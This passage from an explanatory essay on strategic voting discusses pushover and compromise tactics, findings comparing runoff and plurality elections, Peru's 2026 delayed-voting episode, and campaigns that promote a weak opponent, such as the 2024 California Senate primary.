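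Blais also found that some voters deserted their first preference for a fringe candidate, which Van der Straeten and colleagues call "inverse strategic voting". On the ballot this looks like pushover, since the voter supports a weaker candidate whom he likes less. His aim is different if he expects the fringe candidate to lose in the first round and only wants to send a message. Such voters can hurt their favourite by assuming he is safe.

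If a random sample of 1,000 voters contains no pushover voters, their true share is very probably below 0.3 per cent. Pushover would have needed 800 votes in San Francisco's District 7 race, or 2.2 per cent of the three-way vote. Lifting Le Pen past Jospin would have taken about 0.7 per cent of the vote. A survey of 1,000 voters should therefore detect pushover on either scale, provided that pushover voters admit to it and the questions can identify them.

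The widest comparison, Gabriela Aguirre Fernández's *Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2023 conference paper; journal version December 2025), covers 74,063 respondents in 51 presidential elections held in 20 countries between 1988 and 2021. It finds no less strategic desertion in the first round of a runoff than under plurality, and possibly more. This contradicts the common view that a runoff lets people vote for their favorite in the first round, while plurality makes them vote strategically.

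This agrees with the laboratory result of Bouton and colleagues, and it comes from real elections. However, the comparison is weakened by other differences between countries that use runoffs and those that use plurality. More candidates may also stand when there is a second round, which makes a voter more likely to have a hopeless favourite. The finding is therefore good evidence that runoffs do not free voters from strategic considerations in practice, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a country changed its rule.

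*Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* points out that a second round creates several possible reasons for voters to desert their favorite candidate. One applies to supporters of a leading candidate who polls badly in runoff match-ups. These voters resemble L's supporters, or Palin's in Alaska. A researcher who looks only for supporters of trailing candidates will miss them.

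Many voters do not vote strategically. In French legislative elections, a third candidate can enter the second round with votes from at least 12.5 per cent of registered voters. *Expressive voting and its consequences*, from the Institut des politiques publiques, finds that having a third candidate in the second round raises turnout by 7.8 points in legislative and departmental elections. It concludes that many people vote to express a preference, whatever the likely result. Such voters resemble the partisans in Bouton and Gratton's model, and they make compromise harder to organise.

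### An accidental experiment in Peru

Surveys rely on what people say about their preferences, but a logistical failure in Peru's 2026 general elections let researchers study actual votes. Election officials postponed voting at thirteen locations in the south of Lima, so roughly 55,000 registered electors voted after election-night estimates and partial official results were public. *Information and voting* (Gallardo, Velarde and Gutarra, 2026) uses the delay to study whether news about who could reach the presidential runoff changed people's votes for president and for the legislature.

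The delayed voters were much like members voting in a later round of an exhaustive ballot, except that they could not take part in the first count again. They could compromise with far better information than any poll provides if their favourite was clearly out of the running, or lend their vote to another candidate at little risk if their favourite was clearly safe.

Even so, if their votes differed from those of similar people who voted on time, that alone would not be enough to show tactical voting. Some voters like to back a winner. Others may have stayed at home the second time, so that a different group voted. And a vote that moves to a weak candidate could come from a lender or from somebody who now feels free to protest. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about whom the voters wanted in the runoff.

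### Campaigns that promote a weak opponent

People often use the word pushover for a different tactic, in which a candidate's campaign advertises for the opponent it would like to face. The aim is the same, but the candidate's own supporters do not have to misreport their preferences, because the extra votes come from other people, who may be voting sincerely.

The 2024 Senate primary in California is a clear case. All candidates ran on one ballot, and the top two advanced to November regardless of party or vote share. Adam Schiff, the leading Democrat, faced two other prominent Democrats, Katie Porter and Barbara Lee. Schiff's advertisements presented the Republican Steve Garvey, a former baseball player, as his main rival and as too conservative for California. Though framed as attacks, they helped Republicans see which candidate to rally behind. Porter complained about the tactic, then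 paid for advertisements that drew attention to another Republican, Eric Early, which could have split Garvey's vote.

Schiff won 31.6 per cent of the primary vote, Garvey 31.5, Porter 15.3 and Lee 9.8. In November Schiff beat Garvey by 59 to 41. In a heavily Democratic state, Garvey, a Republican, was a much safer opponent for Schiff than Porter would have been.

The result does not show that the advertisements worked. Garvey finished 16 points ahead of Porter, and Republicans had good reason to unite behind their best-known candidate anyway. Fairshake, a political group financed by the cryptocurrency industry, also spent about $10 million against Porter. The result does not show that voters used pushover either. A Republican who moved from Early to Garvey was voting sincerely or compromising. Only a Schiff supporter who voted for Garvey so that Schiff could beat him in November would have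 been using pushover.

Promotion has a large numerical advantage over lending. In the pushover example, X has 45 first-place votes, S has 29 and W has 26, and X needs W to overtake S. Under IRV, it matters where W's extra votes come from.

| Source of W's extra votes | Fewest that elect X | Most before W ties or wins the final |
|---|---|---|
| X's own supporters | 4 | 9 |
| People who would otherwise have stayed at home | 4 | 19 |
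| S's supporters who prefer W to X | 2 | all 14 |

An X supporter who lends his vote to W takes a vote from X in the final and gives it to W, while a new voter for W only adds one to W's total. A voter who moves from S to W doesn't change X's margin in that final, because his ballot would have counted for W anyway. His move also narrows the first-round gap between S and W by two votes. If all 14 of these voters are persuaded to switch, X still beats W by 60 to 40, and they end up with their last choice because they believed that W was the stronger candidate.

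A campaign that promotes a weak opponent doesn't have to coordinate voters, which is what makes pushover hard for them. Nobody has to tell some of X's supporters to desert him and the rest to stay, and the campaign can decide centrally how much to spend. It still needs a correct forecast of the final, as do voters who lend their votes to a weak opponent. Advertising that makes the opponent better known may also make him stronger, and the campaign cannot take those votes back for the second round.
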